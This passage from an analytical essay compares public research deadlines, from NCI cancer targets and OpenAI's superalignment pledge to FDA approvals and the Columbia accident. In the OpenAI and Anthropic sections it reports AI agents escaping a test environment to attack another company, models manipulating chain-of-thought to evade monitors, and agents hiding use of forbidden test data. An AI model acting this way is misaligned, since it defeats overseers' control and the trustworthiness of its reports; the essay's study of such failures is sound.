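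The administration then proposed cutting the NCI's budget by 37% for 2026. The Senate Finance Committee (2025), in a memo opposing the plan, calculated that this would reduce the budget, adjusted for inflation, to its lowest level in more than 30 years. Congress instead gave the institute $7.4 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and raised cancer research funding by $128 million. For 2027 the White House proposed to cut NIH again but spare the NCI, and a House bill would give the NCI another $110 million, or about 1.5%, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, and the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm was asking for more NCI funding, as The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding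 in next appropriations bill* (2026) reported.

The NCI's budget was stable, but it funded fewer grants in 2025 because it began paying for more of its multi-year grants up front. Paying all at once for a five-year grant of $500,000 a year takes $2.5 million from a single year's budget, so the institute can start fewer new projects until its older commitments run out. Anthony Letai, who became director in September 2025, said that the NCI had given outside researchers more money that year than ever before, though in fewer grants. In Fierce Biotech's *NCI leader Letai battles ‘misinformation’ to assure anxious researchers* (2026), he predicted that the NCI would fund about 11% of applications, a lower share than in past years. He later confirmed that it had paid out all its grant money for 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai announces* (2026).

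The 2047 target is still two decades away, so none of this was a penalty for missing it, and the administration cut research on many diseases. But its treatment of the Moonshot shows a risk of tying a long-term goal to one president. Congress protected the NCI's budget, as it had for decades under both parties, while the Moonshot's name became a liability inside the institute.

### Is the 2022 goal just a trend?

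Critics can fairly object that Biden presented a decline already under way as a goal. The decline had sped up by 2018, four years before he announced the goal. If the pace of 2016 to 2019 had continued, the death rate would have fallen 44% by 2047, leaving it 6 points short of the 50% goal, or about 9 deaths per 100,000 people. Death rates were also falling in other countries. *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries* finds declines in all eight countries it covers between 2000 and 2020, from 17% in Japan to 29% in the United States. If the US death rate eventually falls by, say, 40%, the Moonshot should not get credit for all of it.

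The objection is much weaker if it means that the goal is easy. According to The ASCO Post, the US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, which works out to 1.3% a year. The 2022 goal requires about twice that pace for 25 years.

The trend also would not continue by itself, because so much of it came from lung cancer. Suppose lung cancer causes a quarter of cancer deaths and its death rate falls by 4.7% a year, while the rate for all other cancers together falls by 1.5%. The overall rate at first falls by 2.3% a year. But lung cancer's share of deaths shrinks, so after 25 years the overall decline has slowed to 1.9% a year and the total cut is 41%, even with no setback in research or care. Just to keep the overall rate falling by 2.3% a year, the country would have to make faster progress against other cancers.

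A goal close to the recent trend also follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice, to start from the record of similar efforts, much more closely than the NCI's earlier goals did. The target was 50% against a projection of 44%, whereas von Eschenbach had promised to eliminate cancer deaths in twelve years. But the record chosen was four good years, which made the goal look easier to reach than the previous thirty years would have.

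### Two ways to avoid a public failure

The Moonshot attracted $1.8 billion with a vague goal in 2016, so its supporters evidently did not need a precise endpoint to get a large programme through Congress. The measurable goal of 2022 came with no specified sum, but two cases can't show that vagueness helps to raise money, and Congress may have been more willing to spend in 2016.

The vagueness also made a public failure almost impossible. The NCI could describe 240 projects and 70,000 users, and nobody could prove that they amounted to less than a decade's worth of progress. But the institute could not prove that it had succeeded either, and such proof would have helped when it wanted more money to replace the $1.8 billion.

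Every year, the government's health statisticians publish the figure needed to judge the 2022 goal. They made no promise about it, so the goal has something close to an outside judge, which the National Breast Cancer Coalition's deadline lacked. But it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for missing the goal. A president can serve at most about ten years, and the NCI has already had at least four directors since Biden's announcement, counting Sharpless, who was in office at the time. Whoever leads the NCI in 2047 can blame the many directors who came before.

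Interim targets would have helped. On a steady path from 146 in 2022 to 73 in 2047, the death rate would be 127 in 2027 and 111 in 2032. Reaching 127 in 2027 now looks unlikely, because the rate would have to fall by about 3% a year for three years. If Biden had also announced the 2027 figure as a target, the NCI would probably have to explain missing it about twenty years before the main deadline, while there was still time to act.

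## OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal and its dates for automated research

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem. OpenAI controlled the staff, budget and computers for this work, whereas Biden's 2047 cancer target depends on governments that didn't make the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge ten months after setting the goal. It has since set dates for building AI systems that do AI research, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the first of them.

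### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI called this incredibly ambitious and said the company was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was optimistic.

Aligning an AI system means making it follow human intent. Jan Leike led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the team's goal was limited to working out how to align one AI system with one set of human values. The team would leave others to decide which values to use and how to prevent misuse.

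In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included providing evidence that would "convince the machine learning and safety community". This gave outsiders a say in whether it had succeeded, which the National Breast Cancer Coalition never did for its own goal. Leike told Filan that independent checks mattered because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. But OpenAI didn't specify in the footnote how many researchers had to agree, and Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed even about which research was most promising.

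OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the effort over the four years. Leike said the total included everything the company had or had ordered. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him calling the commitment the largest investment in alignment ever made. The share was meant partly to show that OpenAI was serious. Leike told Filan that the company wanted a number large enough to do that, but not so large that it could no longer develop leading models.

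### An AI system that does alignment research

In 2023 companies aligned chatbots mainly by having people compare answers and training the model to produce the kind they preferred. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. If a model writes code too complicated for them to check, they may reward code with bugs they can't find.

OpenAI's superalignment team planned to align a system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, rather than have people align superintelligence directly. Leike told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that nobody knew how to align superintelligence directly, and that perhaps nobody alive could. Many copies of the first system would work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next, until the process reached superintelligence.

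Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the work, because the remaining human work limits the whole process. If AI does a share a of the tasks at negligible cost in time, output per person can rise by a factor of up to

1 / (1 − a)

Automating 90% of the work can multiply output by at most 10, 99% by at most 100, and 99.9% by at most 1,000.

The researchers also had to know whether they could trust such a system. One approach was to train an AI critic to point out flaws, since it is easier for a person to confirm a bug than to find it. The team could test the critic by planting bugs in code. Suppose a version of the model trained to tell good code from bad recognizes 90% of the planted bugs, but a version asked to describe any problems mentions only 60%. The 30-point gap would mean that the model can detect many bugs it doesn't report. OpenAI also planned to look for signs of deception inside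 models, and to deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its tests caught them.

Filan objected that a system creative enough to solve alignment, and good at thinking about how AI can go wrong, might already be dangerous. Researchers would then have to solve much of the problem before the system could help. Leike called this an empirical question and said researchers could measure both a model's usefulness and its dangerous skills, such as copying itself out of the company's control.

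### Why four years

Leike told Wiblin the date was a compromise. Nobody knew how soon very capable AI would arrive, so the team wanted a deadline that was early enough to be useful if progress was fast but that it thought it could meet. It based the date on a guess about when the world would need the answer and on optimism about the research. The team had no record of similar projects to consult, which Kahneman and Tversky had identified as the hardest case for prediction.

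He worked backwards from mid-2027 to set interim milestones. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align an automated researcher. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building that researcher, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence. The project might take longer if AI progress slowed, but the problem would then also be less urgent.

Filan asked what would happen if AI progressed as expected and the team still fell short. Leike replied, "Well, we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal, right?"

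### The dispute over the 20%

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (May 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. His sources, about half a dozen people familiar with its work, said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. They were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike's public complaints supported their account.

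One source said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three interpretations the source mentioned, assuming the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The split in the last row is only an example.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
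| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

On the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year would be on schedule. Leike had also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", so OpenAI could count compute used for alignment work elsewhere in the company. The announcement gave no figure for total compute, so outsiders could not check any version of the pledge.

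Under some readings of the pledge, OpenAI may therefore not have broken its word by May 2024. But those readings defeat the purpose of the pledge, which Leike had presented as an assurance that the team would have compute when it needed it. He had been "pretty confident" that with a good plan he could get even more than 20%. According to Kahn's sources, the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

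The pledge was also fixed at 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute, so if the company's compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. One of Wiblin's listeners had raised this concern. Leike thought it was better to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, and by that standard even the smallest interpretation of the pledge might have been a large increase.

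### The end of the team

The team did produce research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. Leike had described the basic design to Wiblin that summer. A small model labels the data, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researchers then compare it with a large model that learned from correct labels. The share of the gap that the larger model recovers is

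(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 80% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. If it copied the small model's labels, mistakes included, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

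By then the team had lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted, as a member of OpenAI's board, to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after this, though one said it had existed from the start.

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever left the company and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

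OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work for much more powerful future ones. This differed from the strategy OpenAI had announced in 2023, though it is defensible because tests of real systems can correct mistaken theories. In Kahn's account of their reply, they did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

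### An abandoned programme, not yet a missed date

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not missed the deadline. It has disbanded the team it formed to meet the goal and has apparently abandoned its compute pledge, though it continues to do alignment research.

The National Cancer Institute missed its targets for 2000 and 2015, but its programmes continued and Congress kept funding them. OpenAI broke its pledge of staff and compute before its deadline arrived. It controlled both, so the difficulty of the research doesn't excuse breaking the pledge. Staff and compute were the parts of the promise that could have worked as a commitment device, but OpenAI had attached no penalty to breaking them, signed no contract with an outsider and appointed nobody to audit the compute.

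The reports damaged OpenAI's credibility. Kahn wrote that they raised doubts about whether to trust the company's other public commitments. Leike had accepted a duty to tell the public in 2027 if the project had failed, but he and Sutskever left three years before then.

### New dates for September 2026 and March 2028

In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two more dates in a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called this the "core thrust" of the company's research.

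Altman hedged his commitment to the dates. He used the word "plausible," as one might in a forecast, and The Information called the dates a prediction. But he also wrote that they were internal goals, that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them, and that he was publishing them in the public interest. OpenAI could have pointed to these warnings if the intern hadn't worked by September. When it claimed success, it described the intern as a goal it had reached.

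The descriptions of both systems changed over the following year:

| Date | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | A fully autonomous system that runs its own projects |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that would take a person a few days | A research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026 | A system for well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | A researcher that "can work under human supervision" |

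The October description of the 2028 system comes from The Decoder, and the March descriptions come from Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The "few days" standard was public about six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it after seeing the final results. The other changes are small, but they all make the goals easier to meet. Interns normally work under direction, and a researcher can be both autonomous and supervised. Still, Altman wrote in 2025 that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and the September definition doesn't include that condition.

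### How OpenAI graded the intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had itself set the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and published the result.

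Many of the measurements track how much people use the system. By mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its available compute had grown too, and that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, the workday total includes days that agents spend on useless experiments.

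The evidence on completed tasks is more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person intervened at least once.

This figure covers only successful attempts. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they would have done so without help in fewer than 40% of all attempts. The tasks were also at most one working day long, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day of work without help, its chance of getting through three days is 0.5^3, or one in eight. Real tasks won't follow this rule exactly, since help on the first day may prevent trouble later, but longer tasks generally give an agent more chances to go wrong.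 OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

None of this refutes the claim, because the definition allows human direction. But OpenAI never said how much direction was too much, or how often the intern had to succeed. Like the Moonshot's decade of progress in five years, "intern-level" has no natural unit. OpenAI could have fixed this in 2025 by giving an outside group 100 research tasks of two or three days each and agreeing on a pass mark and a maximum number of interventions.

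OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the intervention figure, which weakens its headline claim. It also disclosed that it left its classifier's uncertain classifications out of the analysis, and that agents did very little high-level planning. The claim to have a useful research assistant is believable, but whether that assistant counts as an intern depends mostly on how OpenAI chose to define the term.

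The dates may have helped OpenAI decide what to work on. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company could make its models better at mathematics but prioritized automated research because it was urgent. He didn't say how much of that urgency came from the dates.

OpenAI paused some of the work despite its deadlines. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, although the September deadline was close. In August it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra in the training OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

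### Where the 2023 aim stands

Leike's milestones make it possible to compare OpenAI's progress with the 2023 plan:

| Stage | Leike's date | Position in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know which techniques can align an automated alignment researcher | Mid-2025 | Better techniques, but no satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations |
| Mostly finish that researcher | Mid-2026 | An intern, by OpenAI's own measurements |
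| Solve the core technical challenges | Mid-2027 | OpenAI does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" |

The last entry refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. OpenAI expects to have a full automated researcher, the tool that was supposed to solve alignment, in March 2028, eight months after its July 2027 deadline for solving it. A less capable assistant might be enough, since Leike thought that one that did small, well-defined tasks could help a great deal, but OpenAI's chief scientist gives little reason to expect success by the deadline.

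Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One of his reasons was that OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of bad intentions. Newer models are better at manipulating this reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He also wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than the model before it.

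Some outside researchers are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Researchers remain divided, so OpenAI has not met its own test of convincing them.

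The new goal also leaves out the hardest part of the old one, which was making an automated AI researcher trustworthy enough to do alignment research. Leike told Wiblin that his team was working on this rather than on making a system good at AI research, because someone would build one anyway. OpenAI now argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is true, but meeting the 2028 date would show only that the system was capable, unless OpenAI also had a convincing way to check its alignment work.

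In his essay, published on the same day as the claim about the intern, Pachocki hoped that AI companies would voluntarily slow down until they had shared safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that this was in tension with Pachocki's argument that the world needs smarter AI quickly to defend itself against dangerous AI. The 2028 date adds to this tension, because OpenAI would have to risk missing it if safety work fell behind.

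### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI can already do some alignment research comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

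Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. An evaluator then scored the model on three to five tests of the problem, and the agents shared the results and tried again.

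A method's score on each test was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, which uneven progress lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

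The agents made progress on all ten problems. For every problem, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. These ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

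Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With so many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. The monitors also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data.

A more basic limit is that people had already chosen the problems and the tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Chen and colleagues expect automation to be practical soon for problems like these, which they distinguish from alignment tasks that people find hard to judge. Leike's plan needed AI to do both kinds of task.

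### Errors that people can't catch

Leike was optimistic partly because he thought alignment research was easier to evaluate than to produce. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this is enough. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether good behaviour in tests means that a much more capable system will behave well when the stakes are real.

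People would train AI agents to do research by rewarding work that looks right, so the agents' remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. The agents might also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the evidence is also hard, because tests that share an assumption can fail together, like vaccine candidates based on the same idea. If ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten miss it, the overall chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a large amount of their research could be much weaker evidence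 than it appears.

This argument doesn't show that automated alignment will fail. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to make it more reliable, both of which were already in OpenAI's 2023 plan. Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and study how well the training carries over to tasks that are harder to judge, or use AI to help people judge the harder tasks directly. Neither method is ready, and Bowkis and colleagues, citing Leike's later work, report minimal progress so far on training AI to do such tasks reliably.

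They also distinguish two ways of failing to align a new system. The researchers might know they have no solution, or they might wrongly believe they have one. Announcing in July 2027 that the problem remained unsolved would embarrass OpenAI but be fairly safe. A mistaken announcement of success could lead a company to release a dangerous system, and a public deadline makes it more tempting to announce success too soon.

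## Evidence on how deadlines change effort and the quality of work

Nobody can rerun Apollo or OpenAI's alignment project without a deadline, but psychologists and economists can run experiments on small tasks in which only some people get deadlines. Other researchers have compared hurried and unhurried work in protein research and drug regulation. None of these studies tested the effect of a public promise to discover something, so their relevance to research missions depends on how closely the work they studied resembled research.

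### Do deadlines make people work harder?

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people usually achieve more with a specific, hard goal than when told to do their best. They work harder, keep going longer and pay less attention to other things. But the benefit is smaller for complex tasks, where people also need to find a good method. If they haven't yet learned how to do the task, a hard target can make their results worse, because they focus on the target instead of trying different approaches.

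In much research, whether extra effort helps depends on whether scientists already know how to do the work. A laboratory that can already sequence DNA can meet a higher target by sequencing more of it. Extra effort could not make the National Cancer Institute's search for human cancer viruses succeed, because the search began before scientists knew enough to direct it.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch ran the best-known experiment on deadlines, published in 2002. They gave people three weeks to find spelling and grammar mistakes in three texts of computer-generated academic nonsense. Participants earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another chose its own, and a third only had to finish everything by the end. The group with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

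Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, but did not reproduce the result. The three groups did not differ reliably in mistakes found, days late or money earned. Even in the group with evenly spaced deadlines, participants handed in only about half of the texts, whereas everyone in the original experiment had apparently finished. The deadlines made people finish earlier but did not improve their work. A run with 120 people the year before had given almost the same results.

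The replication wasn't an exact copy, because Ariely and Wertenbroch no longer had the original instructions and the new participants worked online. It was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the original, but could easily have missed a small benefit. The data also showed other, expected patterns. For example, among people who finished all three texts, every extra ten minutes spent on a text was associated with finding nearly three more mistakes.

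In another experiment, which Hyndman and Bisin summarize, weekly deadlines seem to have made people less likely to finish a task. Nicholas Burger and colleagues offered people $95 to log 75 hours of studying over five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

This may be because someone with a 90% chance of keeping up in any given week has only about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of keeping up four weeks in a row. A person with only a final deadline can make up for a bad week later. Similarly, a funder that stopped paying as soon as a project missed a milestone could end projects that would have recovered, such as one that lost months to a broken instrument. Reviewing a project after a missed milestone is safer than ending it automatically.

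Deadlines also take away the chance to wait for better conditions. This matters little for proofreading but a lot when a better method may soon become available. In an earlier experiment, Bisin and Hyndman found that people with strict deadlines completed fewer tasks than people without them. Those with deadlines put the work off until the deadline was close, then discovered that the task was harder than they had thought.

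### Predictions and deadlines

To measure the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Each student gave a best estimate, an estimate assuming everything went as well as possible, and an estimate assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
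| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

On average the students took 55.5 days, about 64% longer than their best estimate. The average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

The students were much better at meeting deadlines set by other people. In a second study, 62 students had coursework due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. The deadlines probably got them to finish, though this wasn't an experiment, and teachers presumably allow more time for longer assignments.

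The four-in-five rate for meeting deadlines can't be assumed to hold for research. A teacher has seen earlier classes write the same essay and knows roughly how long it takes. When a research institute announces the year in which it will cure a disease, its date is more like the students' own predictions, which they usually missed.

Making a prediction public may not make it more realistic either. In the same study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that they would check the accuracy of the predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. When other students thought aloud while predicting, about three-quarters of their thoughts were about the future and only 7% were about their own past projects. In a further experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the new task. A research institute could do the same by explaining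 how its new deadline takes account of the ones it missed before.

### Racing to publish protein structures

The quality of scientific work is usually hard to measure, but *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures it in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits those data. These scores don't depend on how interesting the protein is.

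Scientists in this field usually race against one another rather than against a date. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, so each team has to weigh the benefit of more work against the risk that a rival publishes first. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 4% more valuable, and coming second would halve its value to the team. If the chance of losing the race that month is 5%, the expected value of waiting is 1.04 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5), or about 1.01 times the value of publishing now, so the team should wait. If the chance is 10%, the expected value of waiting falls to about 0.99 times the value of publishing now, so the team should publish.

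Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals and therefore the most hurried work. They measured promise by predicting how often other researchers would cite a protein's structure, based on what scientists could know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

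Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months faster than the unpromising ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average promising structure was worse than about three-quarters of the unpromising ones. Promising structures were also more likely to be in a race, at roughly 11% compared with 7%.

Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of promising proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to work with. They looked at government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups had less reason to race, since only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker for these groups, which suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment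 covering several fields, scientists also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they thought a project was very competitive.

Other teams eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, but this usually required a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

This is strong evidence that time pressure lowers the quality of real research. It applies most directly to races, such as the one between the Human Genome Project and Celera. A fixed date probably harms quality less at first, because waiting a month has no penalty while the date is far away. The pressure comes near the end, on projects that are running late.

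### Drugs approved just before the deadline

FDA reviewers have worked under fixed deadlines since 1992, when Congress passed a law requiring the agency to act on 90% of drug applications within 12 months or face funding cuts. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months for standard applications and kept it at six months for priority ones.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues studied the effect of the deadlines using the approval times of all new kinds of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). After 1992, the agency approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the two months before a deadline (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval*, 2008). Drugs approved in those months had a 14% chance of later safety problems, compared with 3% for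 other drugs. The drugs approved just before a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which was withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA disputed the data and said its own records showed different approval times. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. She had a point, because the law only required the FDA to act on an application by the deadline, so reviewers with doubts could meet it by turning the drug down.

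Carpenter then revised the analysis and released his raw data with a 151-page memo. He admitted that he and his colleagues had left out "four or five" black box warnings, the strongest kind the FDA requires, but said the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that drugs approved near the deadline still had more safety problems, but that the revision raised the rate for the 226 other drugs from 3% to 5%. The FDA had not yet reviewed the new figures.

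The correction shows that the comparison depended on few cases. Five percent of 226 drugs is only about 11, and four or five extra warnings would raise the rate by about two percentage points. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the nearly fivefold difference originally reported.

It seems likely that the deadlines made some reviews less careful. In the original analysis, drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than those approved after it. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also be more dangerous, but if that were the only cause, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems.

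Carpenter and his colleagues argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews fast without the extra risk, Psychiatric Times reports. Their finding applies best to the last stage of a research mission, when someone has to judge whether a result is good enough to announce. The staff who make that judgment may be under more pressure than the scientists who produced the result.

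### The Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch and made a hole in it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had been under "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004.

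NASA's managers had a strong reason to keep to that date. The space station was over budget, and the White House and Congress had put the agency "on probation", in the board's words (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). If NASA couldn't keep to its costs and schedule, it risked having to settle for a much smaller station than it wanted. The board wrote that managers "brushed aside" suggestions that the launch date would be hard to meet.

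Another shuttle flight, STS-112, had lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the fuel tank a few months before the accident. Grounding the fleet to fix the problem would have put the Node 2 date at risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the wish to finish Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying. During Columbia's last flight, engineers who worried about the wing failed to persuade managers, partly because of the schedule and partly because managers believed that foam could not seriously damage a shuttle.

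The schedule was therefore one of several causes, as it probably was in the Apollo 1 fire, though the Columbia board blamed it directly, unlike the Senate committee in 1968. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the board, said every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the people working under them all reported a lot of it. An organization that wants to know whether a deadline is making its work less careful should ask the people who do the work, and not rely on its managers.

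The Node 2 deadline was for construction, not a discovery. The accident is still relevant to research because the foam problem was unexplained and needed an investigation, which would have taken time the schedule did not allow.

### The cause of autism by September 2025

At a Cabinet meeting on 10 April 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that his department would "know what has caused the autism epidemic" by September. Kennedy described a large effort involving hundreds of scientists worldwide, Haslett (2025) reported in *RFK Jr. pledges an answer to the 'autism epidemic' by September*. According to MS NOW's *Months later, whatever happened to RFK Jr.’s self-imposed deadline on autism?*, he added that the government could then "eliminate those exposures". The promise assumed that there was an epidemic and that something in the environment had caused it.

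Kennedy later weakened the promise, saying he expected to "begin to have answers" by September. In late August he became more confident again, telling President Trump that his department was finding interventions that were "clearly almost certainly causing autism" (Disability Scoop, *Trump, RFK Jr. Promise Big Autism ‘Announcements’*, 2025).

On 22 September, Trump and Kennedy held a briefing at the White House. They made three main announcements:

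| Announcement | Evidence at the time |
| --- | --- |
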